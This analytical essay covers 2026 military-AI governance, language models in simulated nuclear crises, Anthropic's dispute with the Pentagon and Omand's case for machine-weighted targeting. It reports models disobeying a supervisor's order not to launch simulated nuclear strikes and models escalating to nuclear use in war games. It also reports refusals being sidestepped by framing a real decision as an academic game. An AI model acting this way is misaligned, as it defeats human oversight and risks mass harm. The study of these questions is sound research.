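The states parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference. Jurist names seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, a large majority, that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Being open to a negotiation is a weaker commitment than wanting its result. The convention also works by consensus, so one government can block the rest.

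Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording of the proposed mandate weakened over the rest of the week. He clearly favours a treaty, but the weakening is evident from the changes in the text itself.

| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028; about a dozen states wanted it within a year |
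| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with the presumption that it would be a protocol, then without it |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
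| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any state can veto a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross said it regretted that states had not agreed on such a mandate.

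### Why Russia and the United States objected

The two governments gave different reasons. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation also claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

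A blunter explanation in Small Wars Journal is that the United States, China and Russia want to keep their flexibility and military advantage. This is probably part of the truth, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are wrong.

Russia's argument has some force. Distinction and proportionality apply to an attack whether a pilot or a program selects the target, and they are enough to condemn the attack on the petrol station. A new treaty would not obviously have restrained an army already ignoring the old ones. Existing law is less helpful for a case like Bakhmut. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify how large an area they may leave to a machine, for how long, or how recently they must have looked at the area. Most governments at the conference similarly maintained that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting.

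The United States prefers voluntary norms, which states can agree on sooner and revise as the technology changes. Small Wars Journal recommends a similar approach, with international standards for testing and accountability instead of a total ban that adversaries might ignore. But a voluntary limit is least effective when an army has a strong reason to break it. The Pentagon's own directive allows a waiver for urgent military need, which a country fighting for its survival may feel every day.

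Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated that way, and neither Russia nor the United States joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind few of the armies closest to using them, though it could affect which weapons other countries buy.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

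The United States and China have also discussed military AI with each other. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that in September the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that might threaten national security. The mechanism could help prevent a malfunction from starting a war, but it would not limit what either country's weapons may do.

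Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

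Bessent's version would require very little, even if it were put in writing. People were involved even in the Bakhmut test, where they chose the area, switched on "Terminator mode" and launched the drones.

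## Language models in crisis games and who sets their limits

A leader can make every military decision personally and still rely on a language model to summarise the crisis and draw up the options. Researchers have had models play national leaders in simulated crises to learn what such advice might look like. Players in these simulations must decide what would justify using nuclear weapons.

### Payne's nuclear games

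In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the opposing leaders of two invented nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more severe one.

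The table shows how far each model went, as a share of its 14 appearances.

| Model | Signalled possible nuclear use | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. That figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because it seems to count every action from that level upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

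Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves.

The models' written reasons were mostly about gaining an advantage. Claude's reasoning for a limited nuclear strike was that it would show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". Gemini's text included a threat to the other country's population centres and the line "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2's text came closest to the principle of distinction, describing its strikes as "explicitly avoiding population centers". Payne found little sign of the taboo against any nuclear use that has held among people since 1945. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, however,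 because a model may produce a plausible justification that had little to do with its choice.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

The rules of the game partly explain this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Making a concession therefore meant losing territory, while civilian deaths didn't affect the score. Threats against cities also gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, though they could see how the territory changed.

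Some of the prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. One scenario stated that the enemy was about to launch and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in that scenario. In another game, Claude justified threatening cities partly by citing its assigned role as the aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The models' choices reflected their instructions at least as much as preferences of their own.

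But the rules can't explain why the models differed. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other two models and still rarely escalated. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when facing defeat and won three quarters of its matches. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have given a misleading impression of how it behaves in a crisis.

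League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a looser game in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

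League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends more on the goals of the game than on the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest instead that models escalate because they learn from a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Both could be, since a goal such as "win" may lead a model to draw on the part of its training where winning means escalating.

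### What changes when researchers change the question

A much larger test found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could recommend no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. In these crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and making nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

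These results conflict with Payne's less than they appear to, because his games gave the models many chances to escalate, with about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. That is still well below the 95 per cent in Payne's games, so the rules and prompts presumably made a difference too.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A leader who asked only once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

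Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language. The model advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival at no risk to itself, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often when it had to reason in Japanese. In 30 English runs where the country was already winning, the model launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This correlation doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint.

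One of the few tests of a more recent model is informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models to imagine that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer depended heavily on who those civilians were. The larger model, Opus 5.5, did not show the same pattern.

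| What the researcher changed | What was measured | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a deadline | GPT-5.2's games that reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% | Payne |
| Had the model reason in Japanese, not English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 93% | 37% | Touchent |
| Made North Korea, not the United States, the country taking advice | Answers from eight models that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
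| Made the enemy civilians Chinese, not American | Strikes ordered by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 32 | 27 of 32 | Fitoussi |

Some of these changes might justify a different answer. North Korea's military position differs from America's, and Jensen and colleagues warn against calling every difference a bias. It is hard to think of a similar defence for answers that vary with the language or the nationality of the dead. On this evidence, some language models don't treat like cases alike, although that consistency is the usual argument for using machines.

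### Earlier games and human players

Worries about escalation began with older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, a single model ran eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 days and could choose from 27 actions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

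*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' and experts' choices agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to state what the team would do.

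People also escalate in games. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most human participants felt drawn to escalate in every scenario, though they hardly expected to gain an advantage. League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action in a way that real life does not. A high rate of nuclear use by models is therefore hard to interpret unless people have played the same game under the same rules, and nobody did so for Payne's study or for the one by Jensen and colleagues.

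The models may also treat the games as fiction. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. This suggests that a model's behaviour in a game poorly predicts what it would say in a real emergency. It also suggests that a planner could easily get around the refusals by describing a real crisis as an exercise. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated, though they may not have found this very convincing because the countries were named after colours.

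### Evidence that would bear on real advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The games test a model that decides alone. A test of models as advisers would need to measure whether their advice changes people's decisions.

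A better experiment would give the same crisis to several groups of experienced officials. One group would have no AI. Another would have a model set up with the documents and instructions a government would actually use. A third would get the model's advice under the name of a human staff officer, to show whether people defer to the machine or find the advice itself persuasive. Players should be able to ask for more information, consult allies or wait, as real leaders can. In a small check by Jensen and colleagues, models that could reject the options in arms-control questions often did, and always proposed conditional cooperation. The experiment should also be repeated with different goals, because "win the dispute" and "protect the population" may produce different advice from the same model.

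Intelligence officers already work with AI assistants in unclassified war games, which *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no game involving language models should influence policy or crisis response until somebody has made a safety case that others can audit. One of the dangers Matlin lists is "decision laundering", in which a recommendation that began as a designer's choice of rules could look to a leader like the finding of an impartial simulation.

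### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Whoever trains a model or writes its terms of use influences what advice it will give. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who should have that power. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* says the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but asking for broad permission does not by itself show that it had those uses in mind.

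When Anthropic and the government failed to agree, the government did more than find another supplier. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The label more typically goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

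Anthropic went to court and got conflicting results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government during the negotiations, and that no credible threat supported it. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

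On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court saw "ample support" for it, that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was weighing its options. Reuters (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, reports that the decision upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The Washington court does not hear appeals from California, so it did not overturn Lin's order. No later ruling appears to have resolved the conflict by early December 2026.

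### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government that misuses weapons, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier set its own ethical rules, the rules for a war would depend on which software the army bought.

There is also a practical argument. Eastman (2026), writing for a conservative legal blog in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the central point is the Pentagon's right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The worry is reasonable. An army could build its planning around Claude and then, in the middle of a war, have to argue with a company about whether a particular drone counts as fully autonomous. This might also justify keeping Claude out of contractors'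 military systems, but it does not explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for its payroll.

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a company may know better than its customers where its product fails. An engine maker can refuse to approve its engine for an altitude at which it might stop without being accused of taking control of the air force. A lawful use can also be unsafe or wrong. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and government lawyers often decide in secret what the law permits.

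Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance rest on different kinds of reasons. An objection to autonomous weapons based on models being unreliable should weaken as models improve. The objection to mass domestic surveillance is mainly moral, because better software makes the surveillance more dangerous. The argument that an elected government should set the limits is also weakest for surveillance, because the government could use it against the voters and critics who are supposed to hold it to account.

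A company should not control military policy, as the Pentagon argues, but it does not follow that a company must sell its product for every legal purpose. Anthropic can decline and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and Lin's ruling did not change that. This arrangement is less satisfactory if only one or two companies make models good enough for the job, since refusing to sell would then come close to a veto. Congress could remove much of the problem by writing limits on both uses into law, which would give them a democratic basis and apply them to every supplier.

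The limit on autonomous weapons is narrower than it sounds. Claude was reportedly part of Maven, but the limit would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a person approved the strike. Both sides of the dispute would apparently accept software proposing a target and a hurried officer approving it.

### Relying on a model that may refuse

A contract can forbid some uses of a model, and the model's training can also cause it to refuse particular requests. Militaries already depend on people who may refuse orders, since soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful ones. Commanders can accept this because they know roughly which orders soldiers will resist. Soldiers who refuse also do so openly and have to answer for it.

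Language models do not yet refuse this predictably, as the effect of Touchent's game framing shows. Refusals were rare in the tests by Jensen and colleagues, where GLM-4.7, one of the Chinese models, refused only 5 times in about 47,600 answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study of 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes after a supervisor had ordered them not to. Such disobedience is more dangerous than an occasional refusal to help.

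If one officer refuses an order, another can take her place, but a model that runs in every headquarters might refuse everywhere at once. A force could then lose its planning software when it most needed it. The opposite risk is that no copy refuses. A leader who wants to commit a crime has usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist, and software that always complies would remove that need.

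A military could probably rely on a model that refuses some tasks if it knew in advance which ones the model would refuse. It could test each request in several wordings and languages, and count both the lawful tasks the model declined and the unlawful ones it accepted. The model should refuse openly, and early enough for a person to take over. A Patriot crew with about a minute to react needs to know the model's ethical limits before a missile appears. The people who design and buy such a system should therefore set its limits beforehand, and answer for the deaths if a refusal leaves the crew undefended.

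### Whether judgement requires the power to refuse

A model that never refuses could still contribute to ethical judgement. Suppose the duty officer in the bakery example asks for a plan to destroy the rocket launcher. The model might warn that three bakers are inside, rate the expected harm as excessive and recommend waiting until they leave. If she insisted, it would provide the plan. A conscientious staff officer might do the same with a lawful order she thought unwise. The ability to object may be enough for an adviser, because somebody else still has to decide.

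Assessing whether a strike would be wrong isn't enough for a system that fires the weapon itself. If the software assesses a strike as wrong and carries it out anyway, the assessment has made no difference. The software has only worked out how best to carry out someone else's decision, and the ethical judgement remains with whoever gave the order. Petrov's judgement mattered because he could depart from his instructions.

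Refusing does not prove that a model has judgement, either. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "nuclear" would refuse constantly without understanding anything. One way to test for judgement is to change the facts and the wording separately. A model with good judgement should change its answer when the facts change, such as when the bakers go home, and keep it when someone translates the question or calls it a game. In several of these tests, the models gave different answers even though the number of people who would die had stayed the same.

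## David Omand's change of mind and other expert predictions

Sir David Omand, who directed the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ in 1996 and 1997, has publicly changed his mind about whether a machine can apply the laws of war. In 2014 he said it could not, at least for fighting on land, but in June 2026 he said it should be possible. Both answers are partly predictions about technology. Other experts have made similar predictions, some of which can now be checked.

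### What the commission said in 2014

In 2014 Omand chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones, whose members included retired senior air force officers, ethicists and engineers. The commission concluded that, with the machine learning of the time, nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Such weapons would have to tell civilians from combatants and judge proportionality. Omand recalls this conclusion in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from a talk he gave on 3 June 2026.

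The statements from 2014 were less cautious. The University of Birmingham's summary says the commission believed that it "will not be possible" to develop autonomous weapons that can make the distinction, and does not mention the state of technology. In the University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, published the day after the report, Omand and the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler called the idea a step well beyond "presently conceivable technology", but also wrote, "This is not something that can be programmed." Better software could answer an objection to the software of 2014, but if Omand meant that nobody can program this kind of judgement, he has given up a principle.

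Omand has also changed his mind about accountability and regulation. According to CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014), a summary by a Washington think tank, the commission argued that without human control it would be difficult or impossible to hold anyone accountable for a war crime. Omand now thinks accountability is one of the strongest arguments for his approach. In 2014 he and Wheeler also wanted international regulation or even a pre-emptive ban, and welcomed British and American pledges not to develop such weapons. He now sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning them.

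The commission's predictions about governments have been more accurate than its predictions about technology. It expected that the military advantages, especially in the air, might tempt states to develop these weapons and make a ban difficult. The November conference in Geneva ended without a mandate for a binding treaty, which fits that expectation.

### The argument Omand makes now

Omand's new argument has five steps:

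1. **Speed forces people out of individual decisions.** A hypersonic missile may arrive seconds after radar detects it, and a swarm of drones may attack faster than anyone can follow. People will increasingly have to set the rules beforehand and supervise, which puts them on the loop.
2. **The legal tests are trade-offs.** A person deciding whether to attack asks whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it might kill, whether a less harmful method exists and whether there is time to wait. Omand says these are "not mystical intuitions" but ways of weighing one value against another.
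3. **Commanders can assign the weights.** Software could then find the best option according to those weights, which commanders would adjust to the circumstances, as they do with rules of engagement.
4. **The system can log the weights.** Other people can examine, challenge and improve them, which is much harder with a decision that a soldier made in three seconds under fire.
5. **The commander who set the weights is accountable.** The log connects her choice to the result.

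Omand claims only that machines can apply moral reasoning that people have encoded in advance, not that they are moral agents in any deep philosophical sense. He accepts that AI will make mistakes, that some cases will always be difficult, and that a crowded city demands far more of a system than the open sea. He thinks a person should take responsibility for the system and its settings, and the machine should decide only when there is no time for a person to, though he calls even this "a shocking prospect".

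These limits make his position more moderate than the claim that machines can replace human conscience. But he gives little evidence to support his change of mind. He cites the arrival of generative AI, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and AI that can write complex code. These are good reasons to expect better software, but he doesn't cite a test in which such software weighed civilian harm well. He also expects the software to make fewer errors than people do, but gives no error rate for either.

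The second step also has a gap. Most of the questions on his list are factual, but whether the expected deaths are proportionate to the advantage is a question of values. The weights fix the answer before anyone has seen the case, much as the damage table does in Arkin's governor.

### Two strikes and one weight

Suppose a commander has one missile and two possible targets. The software scores each strike with a simple formula:

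Score = (military value × confidence) − (civilian weight × expected civilian deaths)

"Confidence" is the probability that the target is what the intelligence says it is. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Command post in an apartment block | Supply truck on an open road |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | 90 | 40 |
| Confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 6 | 1 |
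| Score with a civilian weight of 5 | 72 − 30 = 42 | 36 − 5 = 31 |
| Score with a civilian weight of 10 | 72 − 60 = 12 | 36 − 10 = 26 |

The software attacks the apartment block when the weight is 5 and the truck when the weight is 10. The choice changes at 7.2, although the targets, the intelligence and the people nearby are the same.

Omand is right that writing the weight down gives people something definite to challenge. With a weight of 5, the strike on the truck would still have a positive score if it killed seven civilians, but with a weight of 10 it could kill at most three. Many officers who have no opinion about whether the weight should be 5 or 10 would have a firm opinion about killing seven people to destroy a truck.

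The civilian weight is only one of the choices in the formula, though. If someone had rated the command post at 60 instead of 90, its score with a weight of 5 would have been 18, and the software would have selected the truck. Someone also decided that a score above zero justifies a strike. The legal test is whether the harm from each attack would be excessive, not which attack is better, so both strikes could be unlawful, whichever has the higher score.

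The formula also leaves out the people who would die if a target were misidentified. There is a 20 per cent chance that the apartment is not a command post, in which case the people inside are probably civilians. The formula reduces the military value to allow for this but does not count those people among the expected deaths. If there are ten people in the apartment and two in the truck, counting them raises the expected deaths to 8 for the apartment and 1.2 for the truck. With a weight of 5, the scores become 32 and 30, nearly a tie. A commander could set her weight carefully and still miss this omission.

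### What a log can prove

After the strike on the apartment block, a log could show that the commander chose a weight of 5, that the software calculated scores of 42 and 31, and that it attacked the target with the higher score. This would prove that the software followed her instructions, but not that 5 was the right weight.

Later events can't prove it either. Investigators who visit the site and count the dead can learn whether the estimate of six deaths was accurate, but not how much military advantage six lives were worth. Logs of many strikes could therefore help a force improve its estimates of fact, provided that somebody counts the dead.

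Logs could also reveal inconsistency. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it was short of targets. A dated record of every change would make that practice hard to deny. But a log can accurately record a decision based on false information. At Minab, a log might have recorded high confidence that the school was a Revolutionary Guard building.

Another problem is that Omand describes two different kinds of machine, one in which commanders assign the weights and one in which people encode their moral reasoning through training. The civilian weight in a formula is a single number that anyone can read, but a trained neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of internal values that no commander chose. Engineers could combine the two by using a trained model to estimate the military value and the expected deaths, then putting its estimates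 into a visible formula. Someone reading the log could then see that the model valued the truck at 40, but might not be able to tell why.

Nalin, an Italian army officer, and Tripodi, who teaches ethics to US Marines, would not always blame the commander. In *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (2023), they suggest classifying AI systems by the missions they suit. If commanders chose a suitable system and it still did something unexpected and unethical, they would treat the result as if a human had made the decision in good faith. They also say that the chain of command should answer for mistakes unless a clear and unpredictable technical failure caused them. A careful log might therefore show that the commander was not to blame.

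That could be fair, and it is better than guessing, but a good record does not ensure that anyone is held responsible for a death. Nobody was punished for the Vincennes shootdown, even though the ship's tapes let investigators reconstruct it almost minute by minute.

### How far the argument from speed reaches

Omand says that machines must make some lethal decisions because people can't make them fast enough. This is convincing for his own examples, such as a warship facing a drone swarm in the Strait of Hormuz, or Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. The Patriot crews in Iraq could veto their computer, but they had only about a minute to decide, so the veto did little good.

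These decisions usually involve little weighing of civilian lives against military advantage. A captain who destroys an incoming missile kills nobody, provided the object has been identified correctly. Identifying it is the main difficulty, and the main value judgement is what to do when the identification is uncertain, which people can settle before the ship sails. Values conflict much more when a force attacks people or buildings in a city, but then the attacker can often choose when to strike. The school in Minab was a fixed building on a list, and the junior suspects whom Lavender marked were reportedly at home at night. Omand's argument about speed and his argument about trade-offs therefore mostly apply to different decisions.

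They do sometimes overlap. If a mortar is firing from a courtyard full of families and will move in three minutes, waiting may also lead to deaths, but three minutes is long enough for a person to look at a picture of the courtyard.

Faster decisions may also save less time than they seem to. Nalin and Tripodi quote a warning from Anupam Tiwari and Adarsh Tiwari that moving people, equipment and munitions often takes most of the time in an operation. Suppose an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach its target and an officer needs ten minutes to review the strike. Removing the review would save ten minutes, but so would doing it while the aircraft is on its way. Nalin and Tripodi reply that a headquarters continues to make decisions after its forces have moved, because its orders have to keep up with events. This is a good reason to give staff officers fast software, but a weaker one to remove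 the person who approves an attack.

Jamming poses a different problem, though Omand treats the two as one. An operator who loses contact with a drone may have plenty of time to decide but no way to act on a decision. The drone could return or hold fire. It has to choose a target itself only if the army has decided that it must attack anyway, as both sides in Ukraine have reason to do.

His remaining argument is about competition. He says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that kill without a human in the loop, and asks whether European countries can in good conscience deny their own forces the same technology. A week after his talk, the defence secretary and senior leaders wrote to staff about adopting and exploiting AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The argument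 is strong for automated defences, since a crew that has to approve each shot may not survive a swarm. It's weaker for weapons that choose which people to kill, because an enemy's use of them may put a country at a disadvantage but doesn't make that country's own software better at recognising civilians.

### Early predictions about lethal robots

Nearly twenty years before Omand's talk, Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin surveyed people's opinions of robots that kill. The survey was the first part of the Army-funded project that also produced the ethical governor. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, they analyse 430 online responses from 2007. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, while 116 had experience in none of these fields.

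The survey covered a human soldier, a robot controlled by a soldier, and a robot that makes its own decisions, including the decision to kill. In the question about roles, the robot that makes its own decisions would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that using each was acceptable.

| | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
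|---|---|---|---|
| Average across six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average across situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Covert operations on home territory | 58% | 46% | 22% |

People were much more willing to let a robot look for the enemy than to let it deal with a crowd. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) adds that 56 per cent rejected letting an autonomous robot take human life. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order.

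The sample was not representative. Participants volunteered, often after seeing a notice in a robotics magazine or at a conference. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology. Of the 87 people who did not finish the survey, 43 per cent stopped when the questions about acceptable roles began. Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made these people uncomfortable, so the published figures may overstate how acceptable people found the robots.

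Respondents also disagree with Omand about blame, and many would not be satisfied with holding only the commander who set the weights responsible. When asked who would be responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal error, 77 per cent assigned a significant share of responsibility to senior military authorities and 71 per cent to the robot's designer. Forty-one per cent also blamed the robot itself, which Sparrow would consider a mistake.

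Most of these answers are opinions about what is acceptable, so events can't prove them right or wrong. But one question was about the future, and 69 per cent of respondents predicted that robots would make wars easier to start, while only 5 per cent predicted they would make them harder to start. None of the cases so far is a good test of this. Even in Somalia, where American strikes increased after Maven arrived, the campaign was already under way.

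In the same survey, 53 per cent of respondents considered saving civilian lives a significant benefit of using robots, while 67 per cent considered the risk to civilian lives a significant concern. At least a fifth must have chosen both, which is reasonable because a robot could be safer than soldiers in one setting and more dangerous in another.

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers made a clearer prediction in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. They said autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and gave the example of small armed helicopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. They also warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

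The letter's prediction about timing was good, although its signatories wanted a ban and so had a motive to describe the danger as close. The reported drone test near Bakhmut took place about nine years later. Only one drone maker has vouched for the test, but both armies in Ukraine are reportedly working on such weapons. The letter also predicted that the weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists through the black market. The Ukrainian cases involve national armies, so they do not show whether that part was right.

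### Two surveys about ethics and control

The Pew Research Center and Elon University have asked technology experts broader questions about AI. In the first survey, published as Pew's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), they asked 602 developers, business leaders, researchers and activists in the summer of 2020 whether, by 2030, most AI systems that organisations use would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Sixty-eight per cent said no and 32 per cent said yes.

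The second, Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, surveyed 540 similar experts in the summer of 2022 on whether, by 2035, the design of AI systems would let people "easily be in control" of most decisions in their lives that involve technology. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

The questions differed between the surveys, so the results don't show that experts became more optimistic. Neither question was about weapons. Pew also warns that neither sample was random and that the results represent only the people who answered. Neither deadline has arrived, and it isn't obvious how to score the answers when it does, because someone would have to list the world's AI systems and decide which ones mainly serve the public good.

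Some individual comments are easier to check. Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, predicted in the 2022 survey that automated systems making important decisions would on average be more accurate and timely than people "or else they wouldn’t be used". Maven contradicts him on accuracy, because by the Pentagon's own figures it recognised objects less reliably than human analysts. The military still used it, largely because it was fast. The consultant Jon Lebkowsky predicted that people would not hand decisions affecting life and health over to AI entirely. If the account of the Bakhmut test is true, an army had done so on a small scale within two years.

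Mike Godwin, a lawyer and technology writer, made a more accurate prediction in the 2020 survey. He expected organisations to deploy AI before they had ethical safeguards, and expected a patchwork of limits on particular uses to follow only after some public abuse. Central Command's changes to Maven after the strike in Minab fit this prediction fairly well, although they mostly added checks and did not restrict the system's use.

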